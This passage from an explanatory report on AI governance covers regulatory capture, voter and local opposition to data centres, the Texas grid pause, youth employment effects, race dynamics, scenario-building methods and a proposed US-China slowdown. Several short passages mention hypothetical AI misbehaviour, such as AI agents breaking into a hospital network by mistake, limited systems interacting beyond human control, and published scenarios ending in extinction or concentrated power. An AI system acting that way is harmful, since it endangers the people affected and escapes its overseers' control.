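and the hospital buys. The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970 with the market for used cars, where doubts about quality can drive good cars off the market.

American medicine shows that strict approval and wide adoption can go together. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2024, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Approval may not have caused the adoption, since radiology also had plenty of digital images and a clear use for the software. A test that approves faulty tools would also raise their price without giving anyone good reason to trust them.

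The argument applies best to AI in hospitals, banks and public offices, where one mistake can do serious damage. It applies less to a frontier developer that sells to programmers, who can judge the code for themselves. Good rules could therefore spread existing AI faster without speeding up frontier development. Jeffrey Ding's account of national power implies that this wider use would be more valuable than a faster-moving frontier.

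### When large firms shape the rules

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. A large firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. For example, spending $10 million a year on audits and lawyers would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% at a start-up with $50 million.

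The GDPR seems to have unintentionally favored large suppliers over small ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of them, and the market became 17% more concentrated because sites tended to drop small suppliers and keep Google.

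AI lawmakers have tried to avoid burdening small developers by exempting them. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a Utah bill would have done the same. A company can also support a law that requires what it already does. Anthropic had already published a detailed safety policy when it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. Complying therefore took less work for Anthropic than for a developer starting from nothing, though that doesn't make the law a bad one.

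Voluntary federal schemes carry a greater risk of capture because the largest companies help write them in private. Nolan reports that officials presented the August framework to only a handful of firms. Smaller and open-weight developers fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. The framework also gives unnamed "trusted partners" early access to the most powerful models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish the framework so that Congress and the public can judge its terms. Signatories to the September accord will meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to slow development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors.

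Much of the industry's lobbying has aimed at weaker or more uniform rules. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's broad AI law, but he signed it in 2026. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that fifty different sets of rules are hardest on small businesses. Many compliance costs do fall hardest on them, but that doesn't settle whether the national standard should be strict or weak. Under Trahan's federal minimum, companies would still face some differences between states, but lobbyists who won a weak federal bill couldn't use it to cancel stronger protections in California or New York.

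## How public opinion, workers and local communities affect AI development

Lobbyists who want light rules for AI have to persuade politicians who also answer to voters. Two-thirds of American voters thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That opinion affects what developers train only if people can act on it.

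AI's social context consists of people's attitudes toward AI and the ways they can act on them. They can vote, refuse to buy, bargain over their work, object to local building permits or sue. People who build AI can influence it more directly, because their own beliefs guide their work. These channels differ greatly in strength. A resident who cancels a $20 chatbot subscription has no noticeable effect on a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the same resident can help stop a data center worth billions of dollars by objecting at a council meeting.

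### What people think of AI

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. Pew asked the same question in 25 countries that year, and in South Korea only 16% were more concerned than excited.

Pew's international survey did not include China, but a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos did. In China, 83% of respondents agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population, so the true gap may be smaller. Chinese citizens also have fewer ways to act on their doubts about AI, since they can't vote out a government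 that promotes it.

People who worry about AI may still use it. Pew found in 2025 that about a third of American adults had used ChatGPT, roughly twice the share of two years earlier. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still worry about what AI will do to jobs or elections, and giving up the chatbot would do nothing about either. Such worries therefore have little influence on AI development through what people buy.

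### Why a widespread concern can rank low

In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" one (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites both polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

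These results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter can call five issues "major" but can rank only one first. Suppose 70 of 100 voters oppose data centres, but 60 of those 70 care more about prices. A candidate who welcomes data centres and has a convincing plan for prices could still win most of the 60.

A local decision removes that trade-off. In February 2026, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, held in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously against a small data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). If 5,000 people vote in a council election, 300 angry residents are 6% of them, enough to decide a close race, while 300 votes would have almost no effect on a national total.

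### AI in the November 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the 2026 election to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

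| Network | Reported midterm spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

The success rates in NDTV Profit's figures are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him.

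That victory cost the network a further $25 million that Brockman had planned to give. He dropped the plan after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a late-October analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had by then put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

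Other political spending from the technology sector also achieved less than its size might suggest. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

It's harder to tell how many votes AI changed. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people often adopt the views of a candidate they already like, and one survey can't show which came first. Opposition to data centres probably helped Democrats in some races, alongside high prices and other grievances.

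Politicians may change course whether or not the issue decided those races. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) describes an internal Republican memo that called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Jon Husted, the Ohio senator who lost. The memo predicted that other politicians would avoid data centres if people blamed them for his defeat. Leading the Future may still benefit from its spending, since blocking a bill in Congress takes fewer allies than passing one.

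By Truthout's count, voters also decided directly on 41 local measures to restrict data centres and passed 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Eleven Ohio municipalities approved outright bans.

### Why communities object to data centres

Most objections to data centres concern the buildings more than the AI models they run. In the August survey, 65% of 1,000 American adults opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% quality of life, such as noise, and 10% higher utility bills. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI and its industry. Developers can therefore address some objections with a quieter site or a different cooling system, but these changes won't satisfy people who don't want AI at all.

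Electricity bills can rise because a power company has to build lines and power stations before a data centre starts paying for them. Suppose these cost $500 million a year and the company has a million household customers. If data centres pay 80% of the cost and households pay the rest, each household pays an extra $100 a year. If the data centres never open and the company can pass the full cost on to households, each one pays an extra $500 a year.

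Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. A 2024 study for its legislature found that data centres were paying their full cost of service under existing rates. But it estimated that future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill, according to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. These findings are hard to reconcile with a claim in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) that one Virginia data centre raised residents' bills by 76%. In July 2026, a US House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades.

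A local grid can run short of capacity even when the country has enough electricity. In West London, a cluster of data centres contributed to a shortage of grid connections, and in 2022 some housing developers heard that they might have to wait until 2037 to connect. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. New data centres there must now provide generation or storage to match the power they want to draw.

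A data centre's water use depends heavily on how it cools its machines. In 2024, a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre near Santiago because the environmental assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. The lawsuit delayed the project and led Google to withdraw the design and propose a new one with air cooling.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

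More than 500 American jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums on data centres before the midterms, according to Truthout. In July 2026, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more.

Estimates of the number and value of affected data center projects vary widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts both blocked and delayed projects. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a much lower figure for the first quarter of 2026 from a third tracker, Relae. Fortune (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025.

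| Tracker | Period | Projects | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, in Fortune | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, in Tom's Hardware | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap News | July to September 2026 | Not given | About $130 billion | Cancelled |
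| Relae, in McLaren | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Adding the rows together could count a project twice, for example if it was delayed in March and cancelled in August. The values are also uncertain, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. In Relae's smaller count, local governments formally denied seven projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

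Local opposition doesn't always stop a data centre. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later. Local votes are most effective when the council controls a permit that the developer can't get elsewhere.

### The Texas pause

Texas has some of the country's largest data-centre plans, so its decisions matter more than most states'. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid. He had called the state the epicentre of AI development in November 2025, but by July 2026 he was talking of "pushing back" against data centres in residential areas, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Two separate pauses followed, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, though people often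 describe them as a single freeze.

| Pause | Start | What stopped | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3 August | ERCOT's first group study of large power users, and approvals to power up data centres and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more | No public sign that it had ended |
| Permits | 21 September | Permits for data centres from the state's environmental agency | Over, with the agency issuing permits again by 16 November |

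Neither pause banned construction statewide. The August order didn't cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and it may not have covered sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). But a developer who finished a large site during the grid pause couldn't count on approval to run it on grid power.

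Each project must disclose its owners, public subsidies, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise and other nuisances (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Officials had little of this information. Only 28 of the 377 companies they had asked about power and water replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, 2026).

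The widely quoted figure of 1,800 paused projects counts requests in ERCOT's queue. In August those requests totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Developers often apply for more sites than they intend to use. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 from the first study. The audit itself will cover up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

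ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and state commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott after calling his pause a political ploy, takes office on 19 January. She has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules. She can probably extend a pause on her own authority, but ending tax breaks or giving towns more control will likely need votes from the Republican state senate, according to Texas Public Radio.

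### Less computing, or computing elsewhere?

Satellite images show what companies build more accurately than announcements do. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports that American developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, down 28% from a record 11.7 gigawatts in the previous quarter. In October they started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. Cleanview sells data to the industry, but it measures foundations and steel, so cancelled plans don't distort the figures.

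The slowdown could have come from opposition, shortages of equipment and power, or the timing of a few large projects. Three buildings made up more than a third of October's total. If their developers had started a month earlier, the third-quarter drop would have been about half as large.

Developers can also move. Analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal think projects may shift to other states, and Texas's exemptions favour sites with their own generators. Moving can also shift the harm, because a company that installs gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid puts less strain on power lines but creates more air pollution for its neighbours.

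Even a real reduction would take time to affect AI. Cleanview counts 65 gigawatts of data centres in operation, 58 gigawatts under construction and 38 gigawatts started in the past 12 months. Suppose that opposition cuts the next year's starts by 28% and nobody builds replacements. Once everything is finished, the country has about 150 gigawatts instead of 161. With effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year, the delay would be

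ln(161 ÷ 150.4) ÷ ln(11.25) ≈ 0.028 years

or about ten days. This treats every gigawatt as equally useful for AI, which is wrong, since many data centres store files or stream films. It still suggests that one bad year for construction matters little while chips and algorithms are improving quickly.

A lasting limit would be more serious, because developers would eventually run out of places to put new chips. Nine states, which together hold 41% of planned American capacity, have governors or governors-elect who have imposed or promised a pause. Investors took the risk seriously, and shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell almost 19% after the election, according to Zeitlin in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. But Texas alone has about 25 gigawatts under construction, and an analyst quoted by Zeitlin thinks a shortage of chips will be the bigger constraint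 if Hinojosa stops only projects without permits.

Opposition has so far delayed and moved computing projects, but it is less clear whether it has reduced total computing capacity. If many states keep restrictions for years, American developers could lose some compute or build more of it abroad. President Trump has threatened to penalise companies that build data centres overseas. Such penalties would make relocation harder and local opposition more effective at limiting compute.

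### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI could also change politics by affecting jobs. In 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly.

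The 13% fall is measured relative to employment in less exposed work. If that employment grew by 5%, employment in exposed work would have fallen by about 9%. Some of the relative fall may also have come from companies hiring heavily during the pandemic and then becoming cautious when interest rates rose. The Stanford team tried to remove the effect of such causes by comparing workers within the same firms, which makes AI a more plausible explanation but doesn't prove it.

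Other studies have found much less of an effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption of the American labour market since ChatGPT's release. The Yale result doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford study. If young workers in exposed jobs are 2% of all employees, a 13% fall among them lowers total employment by about 0.26%, which could easily go undetected in an economy-wide study. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with the Stanford study because it also concerns exposed jobs, although in a different labour market.

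Among 5,172 customer-support agents, AI assistance raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and the least experienced agents improved most. This could make employers more willing to hire beginners, but they may also need fewer of them if each gets through more work. Marciniak, who reviews this study and others, also cites evidence that freelancers in fields exposed to AI lost work and income after ChatGPT and image generators appeared.

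The evidence fits a fall in hiring for some entry-level jobs better than mass unemployment. People who never got a job are hard to organise because they have no union and no employer to strike against, so they are more likely to act through elections.

### Workers with bargaining power

In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters in the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and won limits on AI in their contract. Studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's source material, which protects the writer's pay and credit. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and must disclose if any material they give writers is AI-generated. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

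The agreement limits how studios use AI but doesn't restrict model development. It also doesn't settle whether companies may train models on existing scripts. Few other workers could win as much, because the guild represents most of the industry's writers and studios can't easily make a series without them.

AI researchers have even more leverage because they are scarce. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company decided not to renew it. Other contractors took up the work, so the protest affected the military's capabilities less than it affected Google's role. Brockman's cancelled donation is a more recent case of employees influencing an AI company's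 politics.

### What the people who build AI believe

Many of these researchers are more hopeful than the public. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But hope alone doesn't explain why people who consider AI dangerous build it.

In a 2015 email to Musk, which later became public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own work. The reasoning has four steps:

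1. AGI is coming.
2. If we don't build it, someone else will.
3. We would be more careful than they would.
4. We should therefore build it, and stay near the front.

Each company can sincerely believe the second step, because any one of five developers could stop without ending the race. But if all five reason this way, their decisions together cause the outcome each considers inevitable. The third step also can't be true of every company at once.

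The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much risk another team adds by joining the race. When two fully informed teams face an average 67% chance of disaster, adding a third raises it to 75%. A third team that expects to reduce the danger must therefore be careful enough to outweigh the competitive pressure it adds, perhaps by developing safety methods that the others adopt. The model assumes that all teams have the same values, so it can't be used to determine whether a real company has outweighed the pressure it added.

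### Can belief in a race create one?

In 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, because it can make people treat caution as a weakness and rivals as enemies, and so start a real race.

Suppose a company in a trust dilemma prefers to hold back as long as it thinks a rival is at least 50% likely to do the same, and it currently puts the chance at 60%. Then a well-informed official announces that the rival is racing. The company lowers its estimate to 40% and speeds up. The rival notices and speeds up too, so the announcement looks accurate even if it was wrong when the official made it.

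Something similar happened in the Cold War. In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, American intelligence had learned that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its force during the 1960s. The false belief in a gap made a large build-up easier to justify, though both states also had other reasons to arm.

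A race can also continue after its participants stop believing in the threat that started it. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious prospect of building one, Joseph Rotblat left the project for reasons of conscience. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. By then the project was nearly finished, the war with Japan was continuing, and they had a professional interest in whether the bomb would work.

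The history of AI companies partly fits this pattern. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and several OpenAI employees later left to start Anthropic because they wanted a different approach to safety. Both new companies added to the competition. But Google had commercial reasons to develop language models whatever OpenAI's founders believed, and cheaper computing would have attracted other companies. Belief in a race probably brought some companies in earlier and made them less willing to stop.

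Beliefs can also support restraint. A July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", both addressed the speed of development. Amodei called for companies to let safety research catch up, and rival executives supported the call. This gave each company some reason to think that others might slow down too.

Competitors have little reason to believe such statements, because an executive gives up almost nothing by supporting a slowdown. A joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, a worry that the FTC's chairman and the plaintiffs in the antitrust suits share in different forms. OpenAI's training pauses are somewhat better evidence of restraint, because competitors could have used the time to gain ground, but the pauses followed security failures at OpenAI itself. If an agreement let outsiders check how much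 compute each company was using, rivals would have a better reason to change their expectations, and the public could more easily tell a safety measure from a cartel.

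## What combinations of these forces would mean for different groups

Letting outsiders check how much compute each company uses would reduce suspicion between rivals. Regulators could also enforce their rules more easily and voters could better judge companies' promises, but spies might learn more too. Because security, rivalry, regulation and public opinion affect one another in this way, nobody can predict the path to general AI by estimating the effect of each force and adding up the results.

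### Why the effects don't add up

Rivalry tends to weaken regulation, because a government that fears falling behind hesitates to burden its own developers. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts placed competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks. A security incident can strengthen regulation. The White House accord, for example, followed the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

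An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a careful yearly audit delays a developer by one month and a serious security incident delays it by three. Without audits, the chance of an incident is 50% a year, so the expected delay is 1.5 months. If careful audits cut that chance to 20%, the expected delay is

1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 months

The audit takes a month but adds only about three days to the expected delay. Now suppose that pressure from a close rival leads the developer to rush the audit, which takes half a month and cuts the chance of an incident only to 40%:

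0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 months

The attempt to save time has made the developer slower.

If developers hide minor failures, the public hears mainly about disasters too big to hide, and may then demand a crude ban instead of gradually stricter rules. A late reaction also protects people less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that has got ahead of safety research keeps creating risk during a pause until the research catches up.

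The same kind of incident can push a country toward opposite policies, depending on whom people blame. If an American company's AI agents break into a hospital's network by mistake, voters will probably want audits and liability. If Chinese spies steal the company's model and use it to attack the hospital, voters may want secrecy, military protection and faster development.

### Combining the factors in a grid

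Scenario builders can use morphological analysis to find which developments are compatible. They list the factors that matter and the possible states of each, compare the states in pairs, and discard every combination that contains an inconsistent pair. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of long-term technological futures, rated pairs from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). It ruled out eight of the twenty pairs in one of its grids.

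Three factors with two states each are enough to show how the method works for AI:

- The great powers either compete or have a verified agreement to slow down.
- Either companies or a government project leads frontier development.
- Limits on building general systems are either loose or strict, and strict limits bind governments too.

Two combinations of these forces look inconsistent. An agreement to slow AI development would have little effect if each country kept loose limits at home, and a government that takes over development to win a race is unlikely to accept strict limits on its own project.

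| Great powers | Who leads | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Companies | Loose | Open competition |
| Compete | Government | Loose | National project |
| Compete | Companies | Strict | Specialised systems |
| Compete | Government | Strict | Discarded |
| Agree | Companies | Strict | Negotiated slowdown |
| Agree | Companies | Loose | Discarded |
| Agree | Government | Loose | Discarded |
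| Agree | Government | Strict | Discarded |

Discarding two of the twelve pairs removes half the combinations, so one wrong judgement can exclude a plausible future. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announces a plan for a slowdown by the United States and China, argues that a government that believed in superintelligence would never leave it to private companies. If the reader is right, the table's last row describes the most likely form of a slowdown. The combination of rivalry and strict limits is also questionable, and removing it would take specialised systems off the list.

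Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to 14 factors with three or four states each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums, of whom 79 rated how likely each state was and 42 rated its impact. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they had 1,120 left, and a clustering program sorted these into four groups, which they developed into futures:

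- In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward, AI stays fairly weak and cyberattacks are the main danger.
- In "Accelerating Change", blocs of countries compete while technology companies become more powerful than governments.
- In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited systems interact in ways that people struggle to control.
- In "Emergence", an arms race leads to a sudden leap in a secretive project outside the West.

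In the survey data, an arms race, weak governance, falling safety standards and a very fast rise in capability formed one cluster, and cooperation and strong governance belonged to another. These correlations are between people's ratings, so they don't show that arms races weaken governance. They may only mean that respondents who worried about one danger also worried about the others.

The scores for pairs are also hard to interpret, because Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of the two states. AGI had a likelihood rating of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. If those ratings were probabilities and the two states were independent, the chance of both would be only 28%. Although the study is a good demonstration of how to search a huge range of futures, it is a poor guide to which one will happen.

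*Polyscene* (2026) describes a related technique, cross-impact balances, in which analysts estimate how strongly the state of each factor influences the others. This technique may suit AI better, because rivalry often makes regulation harder but seldom impossible.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a smaller exercise, a workshop of about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa in March 2025. The Canadian government held it with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, then chose five of the 30 resulting combinations. They deliberately favoured extreme and neglected futures, so their selection is weak evidence of which futures are most likely.

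### Open commercial competition

In open competition, several companies sell general models, some publish their weights, and governments impose few limits. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list conditions that keep the number of leading developers high, including antitrust enforcement, open weights, wide access to chips, and services that competitors can distil. Weak security has the same effect, so stronger protection against spies could reduce competition.

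Early signs would be a short gap between the best developer and the fifth-best, falling prices, and public release of the best models soon after training. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cheap Chinese open models increased competition, but OpenAI and Anthropic began withholding their most dangerous functions from ordinary customers.

Published scenarios differ on where open competition leads. In "Accelerating Change", power shifts gradually from governments to companies. In CIGI's "Hypercompetition", at least two rivals control superintelligent systems, and the main danger is a war that machines fight at great speed. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, one American company pulls ahead because its AI speeds up its research. The story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

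Automated AI research is the main reason to doubt that open competition can last. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, the first project to automate its research could make decades of progress in a few months if it also had enough compute. In an interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Competitors might still keep up if slow experiments and scarce chips held the leader back.

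Governments can prepare for general AI without settling on when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing concrete triggers for revising plans. Its examples are AI that completes several-week software projects by itself and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a warning that open competition might soon give way to a single leader.

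### A national project behind strict security

A government might merge its country's leading AI developers, or take control of them, and move their work into guarded facilities. This would be most likely if it thought a rival was close to a decisive advantage, or if spies had stolen an important model. The cost of security could also lead companies to work more closely with the state.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts the AGI that companies would build with the AGI that states would build. Companies would design AGI for a wide range of users, release it on a commercial schedule, and face regulators and public opinion. A state would design it for military and intelligence work, restrict its inputs more tightly, and update it in response to international events. The state's developers would be accountable to officials rather than the public. Real projects could mix the two, for example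 by selling an older version and reserving the newest for the armed forces.

Early signs would include security clearances for ordinary AI researchers, an end to public releases, and emergency laws that give one project priority for chips and electricity. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government can quickly restrict a company's model, but the order did not direct the company's research.

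The scenarios differ on how far governments would take control of AI. In "Emergence", companies either work with the state and its armed forces or become state property. In *AI 2027*, China concentrates its research in one place and steals an American model, while the leading American developer remains a company under growing government supervision. CIGI's "Hyperpower" leaves open whether a company or a state controls the only superintelligence, and treats tyranny as the main danger either way.

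Governments may not need to take over AI companies fully, because they can get a lot of what they want through contracts, early access and export orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol, reports scepticism about a traditional "Manhattan Project for AI". The original project made a weapon for one customer, whereas AI companies have millions of customers who help to pay for the next model. A secret project would give up much of that revenue.

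The participants also warned against assuming that the United States and China are in the same kind of race, and this warning weakens the usual argument for such a project.

### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project's plan, called Plan A, is the most detailed published proposal for a slowdown. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to it, explains how it would work:

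1. The United States and China jointly control where new AI chips go.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The planners expect to find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to monitored data centres, which each side lets the other inspect.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts.
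5. They use those systems to help solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence follows in about 2040 instead of 2030.

Developers would have to show one another their research methods, but the planners advise against publishing the weights of frontier models. They also warn against going too slowly, because a hidden project could catch up and treaties tend to collapse. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, for instance, expired in 2026.

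The danger from hidden chips depends heavily on algorithms. Suppose that China hides 1.5% of its chips and can't get more. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the hidden chips could match what all of China's chips could do at the start of the deal after

ln(1 ÷ 0.015) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 3.8 years

The planners estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This calculation uses a different endpoint, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. But the hidden chips would take ten years to catch up in this way only if algorithms improved as slowly as about 1.5-fold a year. Plan A tries to make progress depend more on compute than on algorithms, but its openness about research works against that aim because a hidden project could use published methods.

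A deal between the United States and China is most plausible if frightening incidents convince both governments that they could lose control, and if American developers are still ahead. China would then have a reason to accept a deal that in effect kept the two countries level. Early signs would be public lists of data centres, foreign inspectors, and money for devices that verify what chips are doing. Kokotajlo also suggests limiting research to 20% of developers' compute. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far produced none of these steps.

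Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the most serious objection to Plan A. The plan would attract China by giving its companies research access and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Better inspections can't solve this problem because, even if neither side cheated, each would still have to accept the resulting balance of power.

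Plan A also relies on an extreme punishment. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its machines before the other could seize them, which the planners call "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no clear way to settle smaller disputes before the deal collapses.

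The planners put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply about a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

Others want a longer halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It concedes that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run full pause could plausibly collapse within about a decade. The choice between the two proposals depends partly on how long a treaty could last, which formal models of a moratorium can't determine.

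### A broken path of specialised systems

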